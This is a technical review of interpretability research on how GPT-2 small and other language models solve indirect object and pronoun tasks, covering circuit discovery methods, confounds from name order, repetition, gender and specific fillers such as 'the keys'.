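Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other replacements. "Plus" kept 68% of the logit difference, "with" 47%, a comma 35%, "besides" 33% and "including" 29%. These differences suggest that the heads respond to several connecting words, most strongly to "and". One feature in layer 3 responds to repeated words whose first mention came before either "and" or "or". If "alongside" partly activates the same features, that would also explain why 43% survived. Part of the signal may instead encode the order of the names, in which case the claim that it depends only on "and" is overstated.

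It is also unclear how well GPT-2 small would do on a sentence written with "alongside". In the experiment, the prompt still contained "and", and only two layers at one position received values from the "alongside" version. The names therefore still carried the features of words next to "and", while the signal from S2 no longer matched them. In a sentence written with "alongside" from the start, the names' features and the S2 signal would change together, and the model might do better than 43% suggests. The evidence that the circuit uses "and" is strong, but we know much less about how much the model's performance depends on it.

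The result also means that the three-step description of the circuit (find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other) is incomplete. It omits the word "and", yet a large part of the mechanism for the second step locates a name relative to that word. Someone relying on the description would wrongly predict that replacing "and" has no effect on the signal.

### Inhibiting one name or boosting the other

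The label "S-inhibition head" fits one name order better than the other. Kissane and colleagues examined how one of these heads (layer 8, head 6) influences the attention of a name mover (layer 9, head 9). In ABBA prompts, the name after "and" is the subject, and the head's signal reduces the name mover's attention to it, as the label implies. In BABA prompts, the name after "and" is the indirect object, and the signal increases attention to it. So the head works partly by increasing attention to the right name instead of reducing attention to the wrong one. Eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variance in these attention scores over 100 prompts.

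Franco and colleagues found a similar difference with ACC++, a method that uses neither autoencoders nor reference prompts. ACC++ starts with the heads that directly affect the answer and traces why each one attended to a particular token. It splits the outputs of all earlier components into pieces, each along one direction that the head can read when it compares queries with keys. It then removes the most influential pieces until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals behind that attention, and repeating the process for the heads that sent them produces a circuit for a single prompt. Because ACC++ doesn't compare two prompts, the effect of a word that all the prompts share does not cancel out.

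Franco and colleagues generated 100 prompts for each of the 15 templates in both ABBA and BABA order, 3,000 in total, and traced a circuit for every prompt that the model completed correctly. They counted two circuits as similar if they shared many connections that used the same directions. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, and the wording of the template produced no clear subgroups within either. The two clusters became less distinct when the researchers compared only which heads and MLPs took part.

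Only name mover 9.9 has signals that differ between the clusters. The signals that determine what it looks for point in roughly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative). In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last token, so the name mover attends to "Kelly". In the ABBA example, the indirect object, Justin, comes first, so this mechanism cannot select him. The model instead uses more general cues, described as marking words that complete a sequence or mirror an earlier element.

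Both these results and those of Kissane and colleagues indicate that heads 8.6 and 9.9 treat the two orders differently, and that in BABA prompts they look for the right name directly. The results differ somewhat on what the signal means. The texts that most strongly activated the "second item" signal include computer code with variables such as a1 and a2, or x and y, often without any "and". This suggests that the signal represents being second in a pair more broadly, with "and" as one of several cues. However, a language model wrote the descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them only suggestive. They also kept the original 15 templates, so their prompts can't separate "second in a pair" from "after 'and'". Tracing the same circuits on sentences with "plus" or "alongside" would be a fairly direct test.

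### Other models respond to other regularities

Circuits do not group mainly by name order in every model. In Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording of the templates, with little sign of a consistent split between ABBA and BABA.

Some of the differences between these clusters may be minor. Franco and colleagues compared a typical circuit for a sentence beginning "While Marco and William were working at the store" with one for a sentence beginning "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station". The circuits were highly similar. One difference was that a head in layer 4 acted an extra time in the second sentence, at its last "to". The researchers suggest that the model may need to work out which of that sentence's two uses of "to" introduces the recipient.

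Gemma-2 2B, a model more than ten times larger, showed neither pattern clearly. Its ABBA and BABA circuits tended to separate, but the boundary was blurred, and several clusters mixed both orders and different wordings. Even for two templates whose clusters overlapped, some heads that appeared in both typical circuits carried almost unrelated signals. The researchers conclude that the model is sensitive to finer prompt details than the two kinds of template they tracked.

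Balancing the name orders would address the main division in GPT-2 small but not in Pythia-160M, and a researcher can't know in advance which regularity in the prompts will divide a new model's circuits.

The multilingual model mGPT provides some evidence that the order signals don't depend entirely on the English word "and". Franco and colleagues gave it prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and its circuits grouped first by name order and only then by language. At least some of the signals that separate the orders are therefore common to all four languages. But every prompt joined the names with its language's word for "and", so the finding doesn't extend to other ways of linking two names.

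### What is lost when positions are added together

Wang and colleagues assigned each head in their circuit to a token position by hand. Most automated methods instead score each edge at every position and add up the scores. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show that adding up scores across positions can hide important edges.

Suppose one edge raises the logit difference by 5 at S2 and lowers it by 4 at the last token, for a total score of 1. Another edge adds 0.2 at each of ten positions, for a total of 2, although it does very little at any one of them. The unimportant edge ranks higher because its small effects add up while the important edge's large effects mostly cancel.

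Both problems occur in the indirect object task. To measure cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small in two ways, one of which let positive and negative effects at different positions cancel. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, whereas rankings made by the same method on different samples of prompts disagreed on only 3.9%. To measure accumulation, the researchers compared the sum over positions with the largest single value. The disagreement was 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

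Their solution, *position-aware edge attribution patching* (PEAP), scores each edge at each position. It also scores the connections through which attention carries information from one position to another. This is simple if every prompt has the same length and structure. For other prompts, the researchers introduce a *schema*, which divides each prompt into labeled spans. In sentences about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" would both fall into the "subject" span and count as one position, even though their lengths differ. The method adds up the scores within each span and averages them over the prompts.

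Someone still has to choose the spans. Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas and apply them to the prompts. Claude did this better when it was also told which tokens most influenced the model being studied. For a task about completing years, the schema it wrote without this information put all four digits of the starting year into one span, while the human schema and the one Claude wrote with the information separated the first two digits from the last two. Small circuits based on the cruder schema were less faithful.

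The position-aware circuits needed far fewer edges to reproduce the model's predictions on the indirect object task and the other tasks, and orders of magnitude fewer on the year task. But a schema requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt. If the spans are "indirect object" and "subject", ABBA and BABA prompts do not fit the same schema, and Haklay and colleagues used only ABBA prompts for the indirect object task. Their circuits therefore specify positions more precisely but cover only one name order, and might leave out the features that Kissane and colleagues found to matter on BABA prompts. A researcher could find one circuit for each order and compare them, which would fit the evidence from GPT-2 small better than using a single circuit for both.

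### From two items to twenty

When a prompt has only two names, each is either first or last, so a model could find the right one by position without having a method that works for longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this kind of limit on a related task, in which the model reads sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and answers a question such as "Who loves pie?"

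Earlier researchers had concluded that models solve this task by position. In this account, the model identifies "pie" as belonging to the second group and then retrieves the name from that group. The evidence was good for lists of two or three groups and weaker for lists of seven. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 and considered two other mechanisms. In the *lexical* mechanism, the model looks for the group that contains the word in the question. In the *reflexive* mechanism, it follows a direct pointer to the answer.

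In their patching experiment, each mechanism leads to a different answer. In a shortened version, the original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. A second prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. The researchers copy the model's internal state at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, into the run on the original prompt. If the state means "second group", the model should now answer "jam". If it means "the group with Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

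In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, position largely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the predicted position, which suggests that position identified the group only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this imprecision.

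Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted how the model would distribute its probability over the 20 possible answers after patching, and scored the match from 0 to 1. A combination of all three mechanisms scored 0.95 on average. The purely positional account scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 from assigning every answer equal probability. The pattern of mixed mechanisms held for nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

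The earlier account described short lists fairly well, but position becomes unreliable in the middle of a list, and short lists have almost no middle. Indirect object prompts have none. The results show how a position signal can look like a complete explanation when the prompts contain only two or three items. They do not show that GPT-2 small would switch to another mechanism if a sentence introduced ten people, since both the task and the models are different.

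The balance between the mechanisms also changed with the amount of text between the groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted neutral sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The balance stayed much the same even when the prompts became ten times longer. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional one gained some influence but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no usable information about position for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

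## What happens when more than one name is repeated?

In the original indirect object prompts, exactly one name appears twice, and it is always the wrong answer. The three-step account of the circuit relies on that repetition. But in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is also the subject of the last clause, the person mentioned most recently and the person mentioned most often. A model that avoided a name for any one of these reasons would give the same answers.

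Wang and colleagues define the right answer in two ways. When they introduce the task, it is the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, but when they describe the circuit, it is the name that remains after duplicates are removed. The two definitions agree on all 15 templates, so the model's answers on those templates fit both equally well.

Adding a few words to a prompt is enough to distinguish the rules. Researchers have tested every prompt in this table except the last two, which are illustrations.

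| Prompt | Name that isn't repeated | Name that isn't the subject | Name that isn't the most recent | Name with the fewest mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Mary and John …, John was happy. John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Mary and John …, Mary was happy. John gave a drink to | no answer | Mary | Mary | tie |
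| The same, with two extra sentences about Mary | no answer | Mary | Mary | John |
| Mary and John …, John, who liked Mary, gave a drink to | no answer | Mary | John | tie |
| Mary and John …, Mary was happy. He gave a drink to | John | Mary | John | John |

When Mary is repeated too, the three-step procedure drops both names and has nothing left to output. The last prompt best distinguishes a repetition rule from a grammar rule, because the repeated name is now the right answer and the two rules give opposite predictions. However, the model also has to resolve the pronoun "he".

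If we know only that a model answers the original prompts correctly, we can't tell even what type of mechanism it uses. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes tiny models without MLPs that learned a symbolic version of the task with two templates. A model with one layer and two heads got every prompt right. One head attended to both names in the opening clause, and the other attended to the subject of the main clause and the name that wasn't repeated. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output, so this model can't contain the chain of duplicate detectors, S-inhibition heads and name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. This doesn't mean GPT-2 small works like the tiny model, which was trained only on this task.

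### Repeating the indirect object

Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small relies on detecting duplicate names, repeating the indirect object's name as well should lead it to make mistakes. They inserted a short sentence about the indirect object before the final clause, such as "Mary had a good day" or "Mary was tired". As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about the subject, whose name then appeared three times.

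| Prompts | Average logit difference | Average probability of the indirect object | Prompts where the subject scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that adding a sentence does no harm in itself, so the effect depends on whom the sentence mentions. An extra "Mary" removed about two thirds of the logit difference, although one might expect another mention of a name to make it more likely. The researchers had predicted this weakness from their understanding of the circuit, which is good evidence that repetition affects the model's output.

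But the model still ranked the right name higher in more than three quarters of these prompts. If it discarded every repeated name, it would have no basis for choosing between Mary and John and should be right about half the time. So the three steps must leave out something that favors Mary.

Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens on these prompts. They observed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Neither the original prompts nor the three-name reference prompts mention the indirect object twice, so the paper's analysis of the circuit could not have covered this case. They also concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

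### The circuit outperforms the model

The 23.4% figure is for the full model. Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested whether the circuit has the same difficulty when isolated from the rest of GPT-2 small. They used 200 prompts of each kind. Their *DoubleIO* prompts mention the indirect object twice, as in "Mary and John …, Mary was happy. John gave a drink to", and their *TripleIO* prompts mention it three times. The subject still appears twice in both.

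| Prompts | Logit difference of the full model | Logit difference of the circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 |

In the full model, the preference for "Mary" weakens with each extra mention. "Mary" goes from about 33 times as probable as "John" (a logit difference of 3.484) to about 8 times (2.118), and then to between 3 and 4 times (1.227). The circuit's preference hardly changes, and is slightly stronger on TripleIO prompts than on the original ones.

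The circuit is unfaithful to the model even though it gives the right answer. A circuit should match the model's behavior, including any uncertainty in its answer, and this one does not reproduce the main effect of the new prompts. A researcher who only required a circuit to recover at least 85% of the model's performance, a threshold used in some searches, would accept this one on all three prompt sets.

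The size of the effect differs between the two studies. One extra mention lowered the logit difference by 2.32, to 1.23, in Wang and colleagues' test. In Nainani and colleagues' test, one extra mention lowered it by only 1.37, and it took two to reach 1.23. The studies may have used different inserted sentences and a different mix of templates, so it would be a mistake to treat either drop as the general effect of repeating a name.

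### S2 hacking

Nainani and colleagues call their explanation for the circuit's good performance *S2 hacking*. It depends on the fact that the duplicate-token and induction heads belong to the circuit only at S2, the second mention of the subject. On a DoubleIO prompt, this has the following consequences:

1. In the full model, these heads operate at every position. They can detect at the second "John" that John has appeared before, and at the second "Mary" that Mary has. The S-inhibition heads can therefore receive signals about both repetitions.
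2. To isolate the circuit, the researchers ablate everything outside it. That includes the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "Mary", whose output they replace with an average from reference prompts.
3. The signal that Mary is a repeat is now gone, while the signal from S2 that John is a repeat remains.
4. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from John alone, and the name movers copy "Mary", much as they do on an original prompt.

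The full model has to work out which of two repeated names to avoid, which is the hard part of the problem. In the isolated circuit, the experimenters have already done this through the ablation, which leaves S2 as the only active position, and S2 is by definition a mention of the subject.

This explains why the circuit's score stays nearly constant. Further mentions of Mary add repetitions at positions where the detectors are off, so they have little effect on the circuit, regardless of how much they affect the model.

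If this explanation is right, leaving the detectors on at the second "Mary" as well should shrink the circuit's advantage over the model. Leaving them on only there should make the circuit favor "John". The second experiment would be a strange way to define an indirect object circuit, but it would show how much the right answer depends on where the detectors are left on.

### Is it still the same circuit?

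Nainani and colleagues also looked for new circuits on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. Both reused all the original circuit's nodes. The original circuit's edges made up 92% of the edges in the DoubleIO circuit and 85% in the TripleIO circuit, and the rest were additional inputs to existing heads. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, even to prompts on which the three-step algorithm should fail.

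The new circuits' reuse of the heads supports part of this conclusion, because it is evidence against GPT-2 small having one mechanism for prompts with a single repeated name and a different one for everything else. It would also be unreasonable to expect the original circuit to include connections that its prompts did not require.

However, the isolated circuit's good performance on DoubleIO prompts isn't evidence that it generalizes. The circuit succeeds because of S2 hacking, which results from the ablation and doesn't apply to the full model.

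The overlap figures also make the difference look smaller than it is, because an overlap score counts every edge equally, whatever it carries. The few additional inputs may well include the information that Mary is a repeat, which could account for much of the gap between a logit difference of 3.2 and one of 1.2. Shared heads can conceal further differences. Franco and colleagues report that one name mover receives markedly different signals under the two name orders.

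The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that GPT-2 small uses the same heads when both names repeat, but Wang and colleagues' circuit, with its fixed positions, describes the model well only when one name repeats. The three-step explanation makes no prediction for the new prompts, so it can't explain why the model usually gets them right.

### "Mary Park"

In the tests so far, the extra "Mary" was a person and the subject of her own sentence. An experiment posted on an online forum in August 2026 repeated the name without mentioning the person again. It used sentences such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The control sentences had a neutral word in the same place, as in "Cedar Park".

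The experimenter combined 8 templates with 16 pairs of one-token names, which gave 128 matched pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair had the same template, people, object and type of place, and differed by only one word. This makes it a tighter control than inserting a whole sentence.

"Mary Park" lowered the logit difference by 0.23 on average (paired t-test, p = 0.0024), but the effect varied a lot between pairs (standard deviation 0.84). The share of prompts in which the right name scored higher than the subject fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt. So the effect is probably real but only about a tenth of the 2.32 that Wang and colleagues measured.

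The duplicate-token heads detected the repetition. At the "Mary" in "Mary Park", they gave 53% to 57% of their attention to the earlier "Mary", compared with 0.1% or less at "Cedar". But the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". One was unaffected by "Mary Park", while two others shifted noticeably towards it but still attended more to "John". The name movers still attended mostly to the person Mary. The negative name movers shifted towards the park's name much more than the ordinary name movers did, and the experimenter had no explanation for this.

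These observations suggest that the duplicate-token heads' response to a repeated name isn't enough to make the model suppress that name, and that something else must direct the S-inhibition heads' attention to the repeat. The evidence is limited because the experimenter measured attention and outputs but did no patching. Attention shows which tokens a head attends to, but patching is needed to show what information the head passes on. The experimenter acknowledged this limit and asked readers to point out any misreading of the original account.

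The model may be distinguishing a person from a park, but "Mary had a good day" and "Mary Park" also differ in other ways. In the first, "Mary" begins a sentence and is its subject, just like the second "John". In the second, "Mary" is mid-sentence and begins a longer name. Testing a sentence such as "Everyone liked Mary" would help, because it mentions the person again without making her the subject. An effect close to 0.23 would make grammatical role or position in the sentence the likelier explanation, while one closer to 2.32 would favor the distinction between people and places.

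### Repetition can help a name or hurt it

An extra mention of a name may make the model suppress that name, but it may also give the model another instance to attend to and copy. The small drop for "Mary Park" could come from weak suppression, or from stronger suppression that extra copying partly cancels.

The training of other models provides evidence for both effects. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied Pythia models saved at different stages of training. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model gave the right name a higher score than the repeated name in only 32% of prompts, which is worse than guessing.

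To test whether the repetition was responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second mention of the subject with a third name, so that no name repeated. Across 800 prompts, this raised the share of right answers from 31% to 50%, the share expected if nothing favored either name. The logit difference rose by 0.83, mostly because the subject's logit fell. Using a different third name had a similar effect, while changing a nearby filler word had a much smaller one.

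In a larger Pythia model, with 2.8 billion parameters, the same edit raised the logit difference by 0.46 early in training and lowered it by 4.08 at the end. So the model tends to predict a repeated name early in training and to avoid it by the end. The edit replaces a name as well as removing a repetition, so Dahiya and Blondin treat the result as evidence of sensitivity to repetition but don't claim to have isolated its effect.

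They attribute the early preference to a group of heads that copy the repeated name. When they changed the name that these heads read at S1, without changing the prompt, the heads promoted the new name instead. The head that most suppresses the repeated name in the finished 160-million-parameter model was almost inactive at that stage, giving less than 1% of its attention to the second mention, compared with 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end of training.

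The early Pythia model seems to show the same gap between detecting a repeated name and suppressing it that appeared with the "Mary Park" prompts. In *Detection Without Suppression*, a simple classifier could tell with 99% accuracy whether the name at S2 was a repeat, based on the model's activations there, although the model chose the correct name in only 41% of prompts. But a classifier also reached about 89% on the model before any training, and high accuracy doesn't show that the model used the information.

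Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the early preference for the wrong name depended on their original prompts. They tried new names, new templates, names two tokens long and 34 hand-written sentences with varied syntax, and the preference appeared each time. But the wrong name was the only repeated name in all of these prompts, so the suppressing head might attend to the second "John" because the name is repeated or because John is the subject. Running DoubleIO prompts through the same saved models would help separate these explanations, and could also show whether the model learns to avoid repeated names before it learns to avoid subjects.

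## Do the particular names, their gender and the objects matter?

GPT-2 small's performance varies with the names and objects in the prompt. When Lisa is the subject and Katie the indirect object, its average preference for the correct name is close to zero. In a 2026 test, it nearly always failed when the subject gave away "the keys" and rarely failed with other objects, though this may be due more to the scoring than to the circuit.

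The role of gender depends on the task. If the answer is a pronoun, a name's gender can predict it. In the indirect object task, the answer is a name and the program picks both names at random, so gender does not predict which one is right. The model could still process two female names differently from a female name and a male name.

### Pronoun circuits

In 2023, Mathwin and colleagues used the automated search ACDC to look for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose a gendered pronoun. Their prompts were rhetorical questions such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should complete with "he". According to the summary in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the main route runs through the word "is". Heads 4.3 and 6.0 (layer 4, head 3 and layer 6, head 0) attend from "is" to the name, and the MLP in layer 7 processes what they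 copy. Heads 9.7 and 10.9 then attend to "is" and raise the score of the right pronoun. MLPs matter more in this circuit than in the indirect object circuit, perhaps because the model has to recall that Dave is usually a man's name, whereas the other task only requires copying a name.

So the last two heads seem to get Dave's gender from "is" rather than from "Dave". Every prompt of this form has an "is" between the name and the answer, much as every indirect object prompt has an "and" between the names. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same route exists in a prompt without "is", such as "Dave laughed, didn't".

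The reference prompts replaced the name with "That person". This removes both the gender and the name, so the circuit may include components that only detect that the sentence is about a named person. Replacing "Dave" with "Mary" would keep a name in both prompts, so the circuit would trace only gender. The circuit that Mathwin and colleagues reported retained 65% of the model's performance with 5% of the head-position pairs, where position means token position.

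Because these prompts mention only one person, they can show how the model chooses a pronoun to match a name, but not how it decides which of two people a pronoun refers to.

### Gendered names and stated gender

A master's student tried to separate those two steps in a study posted on an online forum in 2026. One set of prompts used gendered names, as in "Alice gave Bob the book because", where the student counted "she" as correct because Alice is the subject. The other used neutral names and stated the gender, as in "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because". For each set, the student patched the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and picked the five with the strongest effects. Only heads 7.3 and 9.5 appeared in both groups. The student then set each group's outputs to zero.

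| Heads ablated | Change in logit difference, gendered names | Change in logit difference, stated gender |
|---|---|---|
| Five heads found with gendered names | −0.145 | +0.067 |
| Five heads found with stated gender | −0.051 | +0.117 |

With gendered names, ablating the first group lowered the logit difference from 0.107 to −0.038, turning a slight preference for the right pronoun into a slight preference for the wrong one. The same ablation did not harm performance when the prompt stated the gender. The student concluded that GPT-2 small uses different pathways for the two kinds of prompt. But ablating the second group did not harm performance on the stated-gender prompts either, so the student acknowledged not having found the pathway used for those prompts.

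This is weak evidence. There were only 20 prompts per condition, and the forum's moderation system rejected the post automatically. A logit difference of 0.107 makes the right pronoun only about 1.1 times as probable as the wrong one. The post also gives 0.574 as the model's normal logit difference on the stated-gender prompts, while its ablation results imply about 0.29. Besides changing the source of the gender, the second set adds a clause, "who is female", between the subject and the verb.

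The verbs are another possible confound. People tend to expect a reason about Mary after "Mary amazed John because", but a reason about John after "Mary admired John because". *Implicit causality in GPT-2* (2022) reports that GPT-2's pronouns generally follow such expectations. That study used every pair of a male and a female noun in both orders, so a general preference for "he" could not be mistaken for a preference for the subject. The student's sentences end at "because" and use verbs such as "gave", "helped" and "told". If the model predicts a reason about the recipient, it may choose the pronoun that the student counted as wrong even if it has linked each name to the right gender.

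Two of the five heads found with gendered names, 7.3 and 4.11, also belong to the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues classify 7.3 as an S-inhibition head and 4.11 as a previous-token head. This is some reason to suspect that GPT-2 small uses the same heads to keep track of people in both tasks, although 20 prompts can't establish it.

### Templates with a preferred pronoun

A template can favor one pronoun before anyone fills its slot. Research on gender bias, which used templates much like those of circuit research, had already made this clear in 2022. In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) compared 17 short templates, such as "The metalsmith said that", with sentences adapted from Wikipedia articles on occupations. They measured the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word, then replaced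 the occupation with "person".

| Prompts for GPT-2 small | Gap with the occupation | Gap with "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Adapted Wikipedia sentences | 0.060 | 0.043 |

The templates produced a gap almost three times as large as the Wikipedia sentences did, and about three quarters of it remained when the sentence no longer named an occupation. So most of the gap on templates came from the model's default preference for "he" in such sentences. A similar share of the gap remained for the Wikipedia sentences, but that result is harder to interpret because they also describe the work, and a phrase like "a person who crafts objects from silver" still suggests an occupation.

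The gap also varied greatly among templates, from 0.006 for "The … wanted that" to 0.266 for "The … drove because". Part of this variation comes from the measure, because few sentences continue "wanted that" with either pronoun, and two small probabilities can't be far apart. Even so, "he" was about twice as probable as "she" after "wanted that" and four times as probable after "drove because", which is a large difference for a change of two words.

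Alnegheimish and colleagues suggested that natural sentences are the better test, but they warned against calling either measurement more accurate. Their natural sentences were partly artificial, since annotators shortened them and added a word such as "where" or "because" to prompt a pronoun.

These findings matter for searches for the components behind gender bias, such as those Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) ran in GPT-2 small with three methods. If a search scores components by how much they favor "he" over "she", many of the components it finds may carry the default preference and have nothing to do with the occupation. Comparing against reference prompts that replace the occupation with "person" would cancel much of that default.

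*Beyond Patching* (2026) instead compares prompts that name a stereotypically male or female occupation with reference prompts that have "man" or "woman" in its place. Both sides share the same sentence frame and its default preference, so the comparison cancels their effects. But it also sets a stereotype against a stated gender, and if GPT-2 small handles the two through different components, as the forum study tentatively suggests, the resulting circuit would mix both.

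Larger models have a default too. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, tested 37 models on sentences about people in 60 occupations. When nothing in the text indicated which pronoun to use, all the models tended to favor "he", "him" or "his". They cautioned that such results may partly reflect the choice of occupations and templates.

They then added a sentence that introduced the pronoun, as in "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full." The model had to use "her" again in a second sentence about the accountant, and most models did this well. But "her" was the only pronoun in the text, so a model could succeed by repeating it without keeping track of the accountant. Adding one sentence that used a different pronoun for another person reduced accuracy by 34 percentage points on average, while people had almost no difficulty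 with up to five such sentences.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked inside several models for three possible explanations of this behavior: linking each pronoun to its person, repeating the most recent pronoun, and following the stereotype of the occupation. All three affected the models' choices. A prompt set in which all three predict the same pronoun would not show that the model combines them, just as prompts with one repeated name can't separate a repetition rule from a grammatical one.

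### Same-gender and mixed pairs in the indirect object task

If half of the 100 names on the original list were women's names, about half of random pairs would have the same gender, and a man's name would be the right answer as often as a woman's. The effects of a model's preference for men's names would then cancel out across prompts.

But this balance only protects the average. If the logit difference were 4 for mixed pairs and 3 for same-gender pairs, the average would be 3.5, close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, and it would hide the gap between the two groups. Mixed pairs are plausibly easier, because the model could tell the two people apart by gender as well as by name. The S-inhibition heads could then signal "avoid the man" instead of "avoid John".

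The existing patching results do not rule this out. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, random names gave a logit difference of 2.45, between the values for the original names (3.55) and the exchanged names (1.77). The random names sometimes had the same genders as the originals and sometimes the opposite ones. If the heads signaled only gender, names with the same genders would leave the signal intact and names with the opposite genders would reverse it, so the average would still fall in between. The result for random names therefore shows that replacing the names weakens the signal, but not how much of the signal is specific to "John".

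The choice of reference prompt raises the same problem. In an example from *Beyond Patching*, Lauren and Laura are at the office, and Lauren decides to give somebody a kiss. The reference prompt replaces the second "Lauren" with "Kristen". All three are women's names, so gender stays constant and the comparison can't detect its effect. If the replacement were "Kevin", it would change the person's gender as well as remove the repetition, and a component that responds only to gender could end up in the circuit.

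The best available hint about gender comes from a forum post, *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, which tested GPT-2 small on all of the roughly 9 million BABA prompts that the original templates and fillers allow. The model scored the subject above the indirect object in 1.348% of them, or about 125,000 prompts. These errors were more common when Lisa was the subject, especially in combination with certain other names.

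| Indirect object, when Lisa is the subject | Average logit difference |
|---|---|
| Katie | 0.02 |
| Alicia | 0.20 |
| Michelle | 0.21 |
| Samantha | 0.23 |
| Lindsay | 0.28 |
| Other names | about 1.8 |

For Lisa and Katie, the logit difference averaged almost zero and varied widely (standard deviation 1.19), so the model must have been wrong on roughly half of these prompts. All five listed names are women's. Five names picked at random from a list that was half women's names would all be women's only about 3% of the time.

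However, the author did not test gender, and the names are also similar in other ways, including how common they are and the generation they belong to. Any of these similarities could make them hard for the model to tell apart. The table also covers only one subject, chosen because the model did badly on it. Two larger versions of GPT-2 made far fewer errors (0.044% and 0.064%), and the author found no obvious pattern in those errors.

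No published study seems to have tested directly whether the indirect object circuit depends on the gender of the names. A fairly simple experiment could test this by varying the gender of the subject and of the indirect object independently, which gives four groups of prompts.

| | Indirect object is a man | Indirect object is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Subject is a man | John and Bob: 3 | John and Mary: 3.5 |
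| Subject is a woman | Mary and John: 4.5 | Mary and Alice: 3 |

In this example, mixed pairs average 4 and same-gender pairs average 3, so a difference in gender adds 1. The two mixed groups also differ by 1. If the effects add up, that gap reflects a general preference in the model for men's names worth 0.5, which raises the score when the man is the right answer and lowers it when the woman is. The preference cancels in same-gender pairs because it applies equally to both names. Random sampling averages all four groups into a single score of 3.5, which hides both effects.

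For a fair comparison, each name should appear equally often as the subject and as the indirect object, in both name orders, and the men's and women's names should be about equally common. The researchers could then search for a circuit in each group and check whether circuits from different groups differ more than circuits from random halves of the same group.

Patching could test the gender signal more directly. In a prompt about Mary and John, researchers could replace the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a prompt where Alice has Mary's place and role and Bob has John's, and then with those from a prompt where Bob has Mary's and Alice has John's. Both replacements remove the original names, but only the second reverses the genders. If the two had the same effect, gender would not be part of what these heads signal.

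### "The keys"

The largest effect of a single filler comes from an object. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 indirect object prompts, each containing one of eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%), but on only 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects (7.5%).

They came across this effect while using a sparse autoencoder to look for internal signs of failure. The feature most strongly associated with failure was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. Its automatically generated label was about encryption and security keys, which suggested that the model confuses door keys with cryptographic ones and that this disrupts its choice between the names.

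Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested the explanation by removing the feature from the activations just before layer 8 at every token. If the feature caused the failures, the model should have recovered, but the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two.

Their counts also suggest that the feature responds to "the keys" whether or not the model then fails. It was active on 42 failed prompts and 3 successful ones, exactly the numbers of failures and successes among the prompts with "the keys". Nine other features differed almost as strongly between failed and successful prompts, so removing only one may also have left enough of the signal in place. The researchers leave open whether several features together, or an earlier layer, cause the failures.

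The researchers also generated new prompts with four other random seeds. Across the five runs, the failure rate for "the keys" averaged 85.2% and ranged from 75.0% to the headline figure of 93.3%. The effect is therefore stable, but the feature ranked first in only one run, so that result is not. When the researchers left out the prompts with "the keys", the number of features significantly associated with failure dropped from 146 to 5, which means this one filler had produced nearly all of the apparent signs of failure.

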